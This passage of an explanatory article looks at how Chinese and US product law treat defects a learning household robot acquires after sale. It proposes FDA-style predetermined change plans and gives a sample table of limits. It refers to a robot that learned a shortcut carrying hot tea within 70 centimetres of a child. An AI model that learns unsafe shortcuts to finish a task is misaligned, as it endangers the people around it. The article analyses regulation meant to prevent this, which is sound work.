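China's industry ministry is developing standards for humanoid robots, but the country's general product laws do not specifically address defects that a product learns. Under the 2018 version of the Product Quality Law, a producer is not liable if it proves that the defect did not exist when the product entered circulation. That could help the maker of a robot that learned the shortcut later. The Civil Code limits this defense somewhat by requiring a producer that discovers a defect after sale to act, for example by issuing a warning or a recall. A producer that fails to do so properly is liable for further harm.

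In the United States, no federal agency has to approve an ordinary household robot before it is sold. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek a recall, and a manufacturer must report to the commission within 24 hours of learning about a defect that could create a substantial hazard. Injury claims mostly depend on state law, and courts generally ask whether the product was defective when the manufacturer sold it. The family's lawyers would probably argue that the robot was defective from the beginning because its design allowed it to learn the shortcut.

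In both countries, then, a manufacturer can usually sell a learning robot without showing a regulator how it will check the robot's later changes. The United States does require such evidence for some medical products.

### A plan for changes approved in advance

Since December 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. For example, a company that sells software for finding tumours in scans could plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can retrain the software without applying again, as long as it follows the plan.

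FDA guidance asks for a list of the specific changes and a protocol for how the company will collect data and retrain, test and release the software. The protocol must state the results each change has to achieve. The company must also assess the risks and benefits of the changes, including how the changes affect one another.

The FDA would not review an ordinary household robot, but its manufacturer could write the same kind of plan. The limits below are only illustrations.

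| What may change | Test before use | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Time and place for tea | Software checks the entry | Only a time and a room, with no free text |
| Grip on a new mug | Trials with water, away from people | The mug tilts by no more than 5 degrees |
| Estimate of braking | Measurement on an empty floor | Top speed falls as the stopping distance grows |
| Route with a hot drink | Manufacturer tests it for the whole fleet | Never within 1 metre of a child |

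This plan would rule out the shortcut because 70 centimetres is less than 1 metre. Nobody would have to estimate how often the tea might spill. The family could still change the time of Grandmother's tea whenever they liked.

The plan works best for fleet updates, which the manufacturer can test once for every robot. If each robot learned separately every night, the robots would have to run most of the tests themselves. FDA guidance allows devices to update automatically or adapt to a particular site, but the company still has to specify those changes and show how it will validate them.

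Changes can also interact. A new grip and a faster walk might each pass their tests but together tip the mug the robot is carrying. Ten changes that can each be on or off give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and a manufacturer could test them all in simulation. If learning can freely adjust millions of parameters, the manufacturer could not list the combinations in advance, so it could not test them all.

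Mistakes are also harder to detect in a home. A hospital can compare the software's finding with a later biopsy, but the family may never notice that the robot passed too close to the child. The manufacturer would have to collect records of near misses, which would raise privacy concerns if those records required video from inside the home.

A detailed plan could also make the EU's exception for foreseen changes more meaningful. Without one, a manufacturer might claim to have foreseen every change because it wrote in the instructions that the robot "learns from your household". With a plan like the one above, an authority could check whether the manufacturer had foreseen a particular change and whether the robot had passed the promised test before putting that change into use.
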